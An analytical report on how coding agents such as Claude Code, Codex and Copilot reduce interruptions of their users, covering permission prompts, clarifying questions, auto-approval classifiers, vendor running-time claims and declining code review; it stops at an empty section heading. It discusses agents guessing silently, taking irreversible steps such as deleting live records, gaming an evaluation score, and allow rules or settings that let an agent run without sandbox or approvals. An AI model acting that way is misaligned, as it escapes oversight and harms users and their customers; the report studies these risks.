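# Market pressure toward AI agents that run without interrupting their users

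## What counts as an interruption?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files or sending messages. A chatbot only returns text, which the user must apply. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs something from a person. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface.

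People use agents to save time, and an agent that waits for an answer saves less of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a product announcement of March 2026, notes that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent requests approval for every file change and command. But some of those stops catch mistakes, and a mistake may harm someone other than the person who wanted the agent to keep going. This raises the question of whether buyers and sellers favour agents that stop less often than would be good for users or for others. Answering it requires being clear about what counts as a stop, because a coding agent can halt for half a dozen reasons.

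### Where one coding task can stop

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refactor the login module of a web application, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. Other coding agents differ in detail but pause at most of the same points.

The developer may begin in plan mode, where Claude reads the code, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. In most sessions, Claude cannot edit the source until the developer approves that plan. Anthropic's documentation describes three main responses: the developer can approve the plan and let an automated check monitor the remaining work, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send Claude back to keep planning. This choice also determines how many times Claude stops later.

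Once the edits start, the developer may see permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a single action before it runs. In Claude Code's manual mode, a prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user can approve the action, change it, refuse it with a reason, or save a rule that lets matching actions through next time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15 of them. It also notes that a single refactoring request can trigger dozens of prompts.

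Halfway through a task, Claude finds that the application stores login sessions in two ways, and it can't tell from the request which one the developer wants to keep. It can guess or ask. Claude Code gives the model a dedicated tool for asking, which presents one to four questions with two to four options each, and work pauses until the developer replies.

An automated check can block an agent's action without necessarily interrupting a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, which is now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the developer. By default, it blocks Claude from overwriting the shared history of the code with a forced upload. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude usually then finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval, and after three blocks in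 a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to permission prompts. In a scripted run with nobody to prompt, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working.

The developer can step in at any moment too. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Claude classified the interruptions, so the shares are rough. Some of the corrections in the largest group presumably answered questions the agent could have asked.

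The final review comes last. The agent stops because it judges the task complete, and a person inspects the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, Claude adds a "like" button to an application by reading the code, making the edit and running the tests, then returns something for the user to check by hand. An agent working in the background often submits a pull request, a set of proposed code changes to be reviewed before they join the main code. Review at this point can keep a bad change out of the product, but it cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

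### Permission prompts and help-seeking

A permission prompt and a clarifying question look much alike to the user. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers building their own agents, both trigger the same function in the developer's application, and the agent pauses until that function returns an answer.

Permission prompts and clarifying questions differ in where the decision to stop comes from. A permission prompt comes from the product's harness, the software around the model, which compares the proposed action with its rules and halts the work whether or not the model is in doubt. The model itself chooses to ask a clarifying question when it could have carried on. Help-seeking means that an agent pauses, by its own decision, to get information or authority from a person, so a permission prompt is not help-seeking.

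The wording of the request is a poor guide to which of the two has happened. From a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, a turn being one stretch of work between messages from the user, Anthropic grouped the common reasons why Claude had stopped itself:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
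- to request missing credentials or access (12%);
- to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%).

In the last group, the agent asked for permission, but this still counts as seeking help because the model itself decided to stop. Plan approval is harder to classify. The user or a setting usually turns on plan mode, and the product holds back the edits, but clarifying questions are also especially common during planning. Anthropic warns that plan mode may have affected its figures on how often Claude asks.

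The two stops have separate causes, so a vendor can remove one and leave the other. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, has a switch for each. According to GitHub's guide, with `--allow-all` Copilot uses every tool without requesting approval but still stops at decision points to ask what the user wants. With `--no-ask-user`, it makes those decisions itself. GitHub (2026) also announced that users can choose a permission level for each session in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. At the Bypass Approvals level, the agent runs tools without confirmation but still waits if a question blocks its work, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*.

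Vendors nevertheless tend to reduce permission prompts and clarifying questions together. Autopilot mode in VS Code approves every tool call and, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up progress. Auto mode in Claude Code replaces routine permission prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic, it also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or stored instructions explicitly rely on them. A developer who chooses auto mode to avoid permission prompts therefore also gets a model that is less likely to ask questions, perhaps without wanting that.

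The packaging matters because an automated check cannot replace a question. A classifier can often recognise a destructive command, but it cannot tell which way of storing sessions the developer prefers if the developer has never said. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that some ambiguities come from information missing from the request, which a more capable model cannot supply. They also found no product in their survey that used a model to validate an agent's actions against the user's intent. That finding is dated, since Anthropic's classifier now does something close to this, but the argument about missing information does not depend on it.

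Users respond differently to different kinds of interruption. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Part of the gap must come from what the prompts contain, since most commands are routine and deserve approval. Even so, a count of interruptions that weights a plan and a routine command equally measures very little.

### Who decides how far an agent runs alone

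Autonomy here means the degree to which an agent works without a person's direction or oversight. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine it, as the login task illustrates.

Training shapes the model's tendency to ask or to continue. Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. The product supplies the prompts and determines whether the model can ask questions at all. In Claude Code, subagents (further instances of the model that take on parts of a job) cannot use the question tool. A developer who builds an agent with a restricted list of tools must include the question tool for the agent to ask clarifying questions. The user chooses the settings, writes a precise or vague request, and either watches closely or leaves the agent unattended.

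Some evidence suggests that model capability alone does not determine how long an agent works before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if capability were the only limit, turn length should have jumped with each release. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the mix of users and tasks was changing over the same months, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January.

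*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) puts more weight on the developer, defining autonomy as the extent to which the developer designs an agent to operate without its user. It treats this as a choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, the paper uses the same model, tools and request at every level, with the user asking for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

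| Level | User's role | How the research task goes | When the agent turns to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and picks the data; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | It acts only on command or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Often, and the user can take over at any time |
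| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which areas of the literature to explore further | For expertise, preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses datasets and a report format, then requests a login or a yes to the format | For obstacles it cannot clear and for consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Never; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

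*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five levels of the scale and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. It traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

The levels describe coding sessions better than coding products, because a user's role can change with the mode. A developer who discusses a plan and answers Claude's questions is acting as a consultant. After switching on an autopilot mode, the same developer is close to being an observer, the level 5 role. Feng and colleagues reserve that level for agents that offer no means of involvement except an off-switch, whereas a Copilot user can stop the work, change the mode and give new instructions. The user may also be another agent, since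 Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and a question that one agent answers for another does not interrupt a person.

The autonomy scale has no level for one common product setting. Between level 3 and level 4, an agent stops consulting the user about preferences but still requests approval for consequential actions. Copilot's `--allow-all` setting instead removes the approval requests and lets the agent keep asking questions. Because a single number can't capture that combination, a rise in autonomy may mean that a vendor has removed prompts users were approving by habit, or that its model has stopped asking what users want. These changes have very different implications for whether the market has gone too far.

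Anthropic points out that an agent that halts at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always pushes on risks misreading its user. Feng and colleagues add that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. "Too few stops" therefore has to mean that the agent or the product skipped a stop whose benefit would have outweighed the interruption. In the login example, a question about session storage takes perhaps a minute of the developer's time. A wrong guess might take an afternoon to repair, or it might log out every customer of the application, none of whom had any say in how the developer set up the agent.

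## What do vendors promise about unattended work?

During 2025, vendors of coding agents advertised longer and longer stretches of unattended work. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May, it cited a seven-hour run at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, according to Runtime's *Anthropic moves the AI coding race forward*. In September, Replit (2025) advertised up to 200 minutes for Agent 3, its app-building agent. Earlier versions had managed 2 to 20 minutes, according to company figures in VKTR. The same month, OpenAI claimed more than seven hours for GPT-5-Codex in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), and two weeks later Anthropic claimed more than 30 hours in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. In November, OpenAI claimed more than 24 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

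Some vendors soon promised agents that could work for days. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build* (2025) introduced agents that work for hours or days "without constant intervention". The product page, AWS's *Frontier agents*, leaves out the word "constant". Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (February 2026) listed runs of 25 to 36 hours by its coding agents. In one run, an agent refactored a system for logins and access rights, a larger job similar to the login task described earlier.

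Two major launches later in 2026 emphasized selling points other than running time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents a "thoughtful and proactive" model and stresses its price and efficiency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promises to finish tasks sooner. In August, however, Anthropic still told customers that auto mode makes Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours.

| Date of claim | Product | Advertised time | Who measured it | Task | Check on the result |
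|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | Rakuten, in a customer test that Anthropic publicised | Adding a feature to a large open-source library | 99.9% numerical accuracy against a reference method |
| September 2025 | Replit Agent 3 | Up to 200 minutes | Replit | Not named | None described |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | More than 7 hours | OpenAI | "Large, complex tasks" | The company reports a successful result |
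| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 30 hours | Anthropic, with a similar customer testimonial | Not named in the launch post | None described |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | More than 24 hours | OpenAI | Not named | The company reports a successful result |
| February 2026 | Cursor's long-running agents | 25, 30 and 36 hours; 52 hours in a customer testimonial | Cursor and a customer | A login system, a mobile app and a chat platform; the 52-hour task is not named | Merge rates similar to other agents', across the preview |
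| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with auto mode | "Hours" | Anthropic, without a measurement | "Large tasks" | None described |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No unattended hours; about 40 minutes per task | OpenAI, in a simulation | A benchmark of computer use | A score of 72.6% |

Rakuten's run has the fullest public record. According to *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*, an Anthropic customer story that appears to describe the same run, engineer Kenta Naruse asked Claude to implement a method for extracting a language model's internal activations in vLLM, a library with 12.5 million lines of code. Naruse wrote no code himself, but he gave "occasional guidance". Claude therefore worked for seven hours, but not necessarily alone the whole time.

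The claims for Sonnet 4.5 are less detailed. Anthropic's launch post describes the model "maintaining focus" on complex tasks, without naming one. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (Nolan, 2025) adds that it built an entire application. *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours* (Crouse, 2025) attributes the customer testimonial to Sean Ward, the chief executive of iGent AI, and gives a figure of more than 30 hours but no particular job. OpenAI reports that its models kept fixing test failures until they succeeded, but The Decoder noted that the company shared no details of the 24-hour workloads.

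Cursor's agents built a web browser over about a week in January 2026, and the company published the code, so outsiders could inspect it. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026). The developer Simon Willison found that the agents had written more than a million lines, but that at first the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Knowing how long the agents ran would not have revealed either problem. According to Willison, Cursor appeared to fix both within days.

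The advertised hours are also best cases. OpenAI and Anthropic report that a model has worked for a certain number of hours, without giving the number of attempts or the share that failed. In ordinary use, even the exceptionally long Claude Code turns described earlier lasted about 45 minutes.

### Running time, task length and interruptions

"Long-running" can refer to three different quantities:

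- elapsed time, which is how long the agent takes by the clock;
- human task time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the same job;
- time between interruptions, which is how long the agent works before a person has to answer or step in.

Suppose a developer would need six hours to refactor a login module, and an agent does it in one hour of work, stopping to ask three evenly spaced questions. The human task time is six hours, the elapsed time is one hour plus the developer's reply time, and the time between interruptions is 15 minutes. A slower agent that took seven hours and asked nothing would make a better advertisement, even if it guessed wrong about how to store sessions.

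A long and productive run suggests that the model can stay on course, since earlier agents often lost track of their goal or declared a job finished when it wasn't. But run length also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work past the limit on how much text it handles at once because it repeatedly compresses its own history, which OpenAI calls compaction. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a cruder method called the Ralph loop, in which a short script keeps restarting the agent on the next unfinished task. Anthropic has used a version that asks the agent whether it has really finished each time it claims to be done. A loop like this can add hours to a run whether or not they improve the result.

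A better model may also need less time, so ranking models by how long they run can put the weaker one first. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tries to capture human task time with its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The measure therefore accounts for the difficulty of the work and includes a standard for success, while most advertised running times do neither. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* nevertheless uses METR's trend to introduce its own long runs, which makes the two measures easy to confuse. They can differ widely. In April 2026, Osmani extrapolated METR's long-term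 trend and expected agents to complete day-long tasks by 2028, at least two years after OpenAI advertised a run of more than 24 hours. METR's more recent measurements show faster growth, so 2028 is probably too late, but a day of running time still isn't equivalent to a day of human work.

Time between interruptions depends heavily on the product's settings. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. She attributes this to sessions pausing less often. With most permission prompts gone, the interval would grow even if the model had not improved. Vorwerck gives no starting figure, so the increase could be from one minute to nine or from ten minutes to ninety, and a developer can do far more with ninety minutes than with nine. She also does not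 separate permission prompts from clarifying questions. Auto mode discourages both, so some of the increase may come from Claude not asking questions that users would have wanted to answer.

### Uninterrupted work as extra output

Vendors often describe supervision as a chore. Anthropic has run a workshop called "Stop babysitting your agents", according to its conference programme, *Rakuten's AI-nization*. Cursor quotes Zack Jackson, a software architect, as saying he can start a 52-hour task that he doesn't have to "babysit". Vendors promise that people will finish more work with the time they save on supervision.

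Anthropic reports that, among organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted auto mode, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It does not explain how it calculated the figure or exactly whom it compared. The comparison seems to be with colleagues who kept another setting. If so, the difference may have little to do with auto mode.

Suppose a company's keenest developers each submit ten pull requests a week and the rest each submit eight, whichever permission setting they use. If only the keenest developers switch to auto mode, each auto mode user will submit 25% more pull requests than each of the other developers, even though auto mode has changed nothing.

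Anthropic's customer stories suggest that enthusiasts adopt auto mode first. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, was building a tool to approve routine actions automatically. He now often runs three or four sessions at once. At the payroll company Gusto, Martin Emde has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. Both would probably produce a lot of code under any setting, so the 25% figure may overstate auto mode's benefit. It could also understate the benefit if people choose auto mode for large jobs that yield fewer pull requests.

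OpenAI's equivalent claim has a different weakness. The company reported in November 2025 that its engineers ship roughly 70% more pull requests since adopting Codex, and that 95% of them use it weekly. Because so few engineers don't use it, the increase can mainly be judged against the same engineers' past work. Over that period the models improved, the engineers gained experience, and their projects may have changed. Even if Codex caused the whole increase, OpenAI does not separate the effect of fewer interruptions from the effects of everything else the product does.

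A randomised trial would give a much clearer answer. A company could assign some developers to auto mode and others to manual approval, then compare how much of their work it kept and how much it later had to repair. Anthropic ran a controlled experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands, but its announcement doesn't report one on output. Its August rollout allows a weaker comparison. Auto mode became the default on Team plans while Enterprise customers still had to opt in, so Anthropic could compare how output changed in the two groups. That comparison would include people who had not sought out the setting.

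Pull requests also vary in size, so counting them is an uneven measure of work. Jackson's 52-hour task produced one pull request with 151,000 lines of code, which counts the same as a one-line correction. Cursor's preview offers a somewhat better test, because it reports that long-running agents produced much larger pull requests with merge rates comparable to those of other agents. A merge shows that somebody accepted the code, but not how carefully they read it. Osmani warns that auditing 24 hours of autonomous activity takes a lot of human time. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, another Rakuten story, likewise identifies human judgment as the new constraint once agents work around the clock. Users may have to spend some of the attention they save during a run on reviewing the results afterward.

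### Questions and control as selling points

The same vendors also sell ways for people to stay involved. Cursor's long-running agents propose a plan and wait for approval before they start, because a slightly wrong assumption early on can ruin a long run. OpenAI presents its Codex models as easy to steer during a task and advises developers to review the work before putting it into use. Google offers an inbox called Mission Control for agents that need a decision. Osmani explains that an agent can pause for hours with its working state intact, use no computing power during that time, and resume almost at once when someone answers. The work is still delayed until that person responds.

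Even in Anthropic's testimonials for auto mode, some users want to approve certain actions themselves. Zhou returns to interactive mode when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, and checks each comment before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, verifies every tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three value uninterrupted work but make exceptions where a mistake could affect someone else or do serious damage.

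OpenAI advertises its model's questions more than other vendors do. It promises that GPT-6 Astra will fill in routine gaps from context and ask "focused questions" when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. In the login example, Astra could ask which way of storing sessions to keep, then update unrelated tests while it waits, so the question would cause the developer little delay.

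The benefit depends on whether the model recognises that the storage choice matters. OpenAI gives examples of the behaviour, but its launch post does not report how often Astra asks when it should, or how often it guesses wrong after getting no answer. Buyers comparing products can find figures for hours of work much more easily than figures for the quality of an agent's questions.

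## Why did coding agents move into the background?

Since 2025, vendors have built coding agents that run on a remote computer while the user is elsewhere and return a pull request at the end. Even a well-chosen question from such an agent delays the work if nobody is there to answer it.

Earlier AI coding tools offered code completion and chat, and a developer had to accept or paste in each piece of code. In 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a model that turned plain-language requests into code and powered the original GitHub Copilot, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025). *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, dates the first assistant with agent-like abilities to 2024 and notes that almost every major AI provider had a coding agent by spring 2025.

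Three companies then launched background agents within five days. OpenAI announced a cloud agent on 16 May, reusing the name Codex (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). GitHub (2025) released a preview of its Copilot coding agent on 19 May, and Google opened its agent, Jules, to the public the next day. Anthropic followed in October with a web version of Claude Code. Willison's *Claude Code for web* (2025) called it Anthropic's answer to Codex and Jules.

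A developer assigns Copilot's agent an issue (a written description of a bug or feature), as they would assign it to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer on a remote server), copies the code and adds its changes to a draft pull request as it works. It tags the developer for review when it finishes.

In *The third era of AI software development*, Truell (2026) attributes the move to the limits of interactive agents, which need the developer's attention at every step and compete for resources on the developer's machine. A person can therefore run only a few at a time. Cloud agents remove both limits. OpenAI's engineers mostly used Codex for repetitive jobs that would otherwise break their concentration, and the company predicted that delegating work to several agents at once would become the standard way to write software.

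Running an agent on a remote machine also reduces the need for permission prompts. On a developer's laptop, a bad command can reach personal files and saved passwords. Codex originally ran in an isolated container with no internet access, where it could reach little besides a copy of the code, so letting it run commands without asking was fairly safe.

Truell reports that cloud agents created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged internally in early 2026. Cursor sells these agents, so its staff probably use them more than most developers do. Industry-wide figures are much less precise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study of 224 organisations, but that figure includes code written with a person present and omits AI use that left no trace. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent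 returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions but excluded non-interactive use, which it called a substantial share of activity.

### The cost of a delayed answer

In the interactive sessions Anthropic studied, users typically sent about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. A background run may have just one prompt, at the start, so if a planning decision comes up later, the agent must make it itself or wait for the user.

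Suppose the developer assigns the login refactoring at 10 p.m. and goes to bed. Ten minutes later, the agent discovers the two ways of storing sessions. The rest of the job will take seven hours, and the developer will be back at 8 a.m. The agent has three options:

- **Block.** The developer answers at 8 a.m. and the agent finishes at 3 p.m.
- **Guess.** The agent finishes shortly after 5 a.m. If it guessed right, the work is ready when the developer returns. If it guessed wrong and the developer needs half an hour to notice, a second attempt finishes at 3:30 p.m.
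- **Proceed and record the assumption.** The agent guesses but states its choice at the top of the pull request, so the developer can spot a mistake within a minute or two.

An agent that guesses instead of asking risks losing half an hour to save seven hours. On time alone, guessing is worthwhile if the agent is right more than one time in fifteen. In an interactive session, where the user can answer in a minute, the same guess would not be worth the risk.

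That calculation holds only if the developer notices a wrong guess and can throw away the night's work. If the mistake reaches production, it could log out every customer. Recording the assumption makes that less likely and takes the agent almost no effort, so there is little reason to guess silently.

The first background products handled uncertainty in different ways. When Codex launched, users could watch a task but not redirect it, and the agent reported uncertainty and failed tests at the end. *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) describes an agent that shows its plan before making changes, when the user is more likely to be around, and lets the user modify the plan during the run. Jules can also ask questions while it works in the background, according to The Decoder.

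Users may want to check an agent's work before it finishes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than only at the end. But developers can't respond to these checkpoints while they are asleep.

### Seven hours at Nuro

Vorwerck reports that Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer mentioned earlier, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

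With manual approval, the first command that needed permission would have stopped the agent until Zhou returned. The approval tool he had been building might have stopped it too, since it asked a person on Slack to approve sensitive actions. Zhou says only auto mode makes this kind of work possible. A mode with no permission checks would also have kept the agent running, but Nuro considered that too dangerous to allow.

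The work also suited an unattended agent. Zhou's team uses overnight agents to improve its driving software's evaluation scores. An agent studies cases where the software missed something, proposes a change, runs experiments and tries again. It can use the score to judge whether a change helped, so it rarely needs to ask a person. The login task has no comparable score, because both ways of storing sessions could pass every test.

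A score can also lead an agent to make the wrong change. For example, an agent could reduce missed detections by making the software raise more false alarms, and it would look successful unless the evaluation also counted false alarms. Vorwerck does not report what the three pull requests changed, whether Nuro merged them or how long they took to review.

### What final review can and cannot catch

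Final review works best when an agent's only output is code. By default, GitHub lets Copilot's agent change only branches (separate copies of the code) that the agent created. The developer who requested a pull request cannot approve it, and automated build and deployment steps wait for a person's permission. If the agent picks the wrong way to store sessions, a reviewer can reject the change before it affects any customer.

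Rejecting the code does not reverse anything else the agent did during the night. If it emailed customers at 2 a.m. to warn them about a forced logout, they have read it by 8. If it tested its changes on the live database and deleted session records, the company needs a backup to restore them. An agent that guesses should therefore take only steps it can undo and leave the others until someone answers.

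Isolation prevents many of these accidents, but vendors have reasons to loosen it. Less than three weeks after launching Codex, OpenAI let users give it internet access. GitHub restricts Copilot's agent to a list of trusted internet destinations, but customers can change the list and connect the agent to outside data and tools. Such connections make the agent more useful, but they can let it do things that a reviewer can't undo.

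Reviewers can also miss problems in the code. Truell says that Cursor's cloud agents return logs, video recordings and live previews instead of line-by-line changes, which makes their work quicker to check. But a video of a successful login would look the same however the agent had stored the session.

### More code, less review

Agents have increased the amount of code faster than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of their AI use and a matched comparison. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan, developers using AI tools produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

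Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. Using this estimate and equal weights chosen for illustration, the standard economic formula for output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A and H are AI and human effort relative to their starting levels. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 increases output by about 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%. Human effort presumably includes deciding what to build as well as reviewing code, so the estimate does not show that review in particular is the bottleneck.

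*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on review. It followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI may not have caused all of that increase. The study's main estimate, which compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months, was a 1.46-fold increase. Some other methods gave smaller effects.

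Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, roughly doubling the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% also describes early 2025, about nine times as many pull requests now go without human review, because the unreviewed share nearly tripled while the total more than tripled.

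The developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, and the company introduced its in-house agents only near the end. The study therefore measures AI coding in general, and a developer was probably present for much of it. The company also had a public target and did not limit AI spending, so its output probably rose more than it would at most firms.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) separates pull requests submitted by agents from those submitted by people who worked with an agent, and compares them within the same open-source projects over the same period. The averages below combine the paper's figures for contributors who had previously written different amounts of code for each project.

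| Who submitted the pull request | Share merged | Average time to merge | Merged with no outside human comment or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent, under its own account | 55% | 2.4 days | 2% |
| A person working with an agent | 81% | 0.4 days | 79% |
| A person, with no agent identified | 83% | 3.1 days | 20% |

The first row most clearly represents background agents, and people responded to nearly all of its pull requests. Pull requests went unreviewed mainly when people submitted AI-assisted code under their own names. Some of these people may have checked the code carefully first, which the project's records would not show. Others may have submitted a background agent's work, since Codex lets users open a pull request from its results. Gao and colleagues suspect that many of these submissions were easy fixes, but they did not analyse the tasks.

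Other studies differ on how much attention AI code gets. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories. It warns, however, that maintainers may look at code without leaving a comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's on average, but those from four of the five agents received more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

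These results would be consistent if reviewers spend more effort on the AI code they examine while letting more of it through unexamined. He and colleagues similarly found that, after the target was set, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge, even as the company's overall rate of human review fell. The strain may also affect code that people write themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

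Less review has not yet led to an obvious rise in faults. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. But the researchers caution that these measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. A mistake in session storage that surfaced a month later would fall outside the two-week window.

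## How do auto-approve and permission-skipping modes work?

Final review comes after an agent has run its commands, and the product's permission settings determine whether anyone checks them beforehand. The main designs, from most to least interrupting, are approval of each action, allow rules, session-wide grants, sandboxed auto-approval, automated review and bypass. Products usually offer several of these, and users can combine them.

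One command shows how the six modes differ. While refactoring the login module, Claude writes a short Python program to convert customers' sessions to the new storage format, then tries to run it with `python migrate_sessions.py`. The developer wanted to try this on a test copy of the database, but Claude has mistakenly put the live database's address in the program. If the program runs, it will log out every customer.

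### Prompts, allow rules and session-wide grants

In manual mode, Claude needs approval for almost everything except reading files, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer gets one prompt when Claude creates the program and another when Claude tries to run it. The command doesn't mention a database, so the developer can catch the mistake only by reading the program.

An allow rule removes the permission prompt for matching commands. Anthropic explains that written instructions, by contrast, influence what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code permits. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, the harness checks deny rules first, then the permission mode, then allow rules. It asks a person only if none of these allows or blocks the action.

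A narrow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` lets Claude run the project's tests, while `Bash(python:*)` lets it run any command that begins with `python`. A Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other shell commands, so Anthropic considers such a rule "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. A developer might save the rule to avoid approving each harmless script, and the session migration would then run without a prompt too.

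Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, likewise advise users of OpenAI's Codex to allow specific commands instead of everything that starts with `python`. A rule that allows a command can even switch off the other safeguards. The paper describes a settings file at OpenAI that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

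Session-wide grants cover a type of action until the session ends. In Claude Code's accept-edits mode, Claude can change files in the project and run common file commands, including deletions, without asking. Claude still needs approval to run a Python program, but not to create one, so the developer may approve running a program they have never seen.

Some permissions last longer than users might expect. Anthropic ends permission to edit files when the session ends, but keeps applying a saved approval for a shell command throughout the project directory. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions keep widening an agent's access, and that products have no principled way to narrow it again.

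### Sandboxed auto-approval

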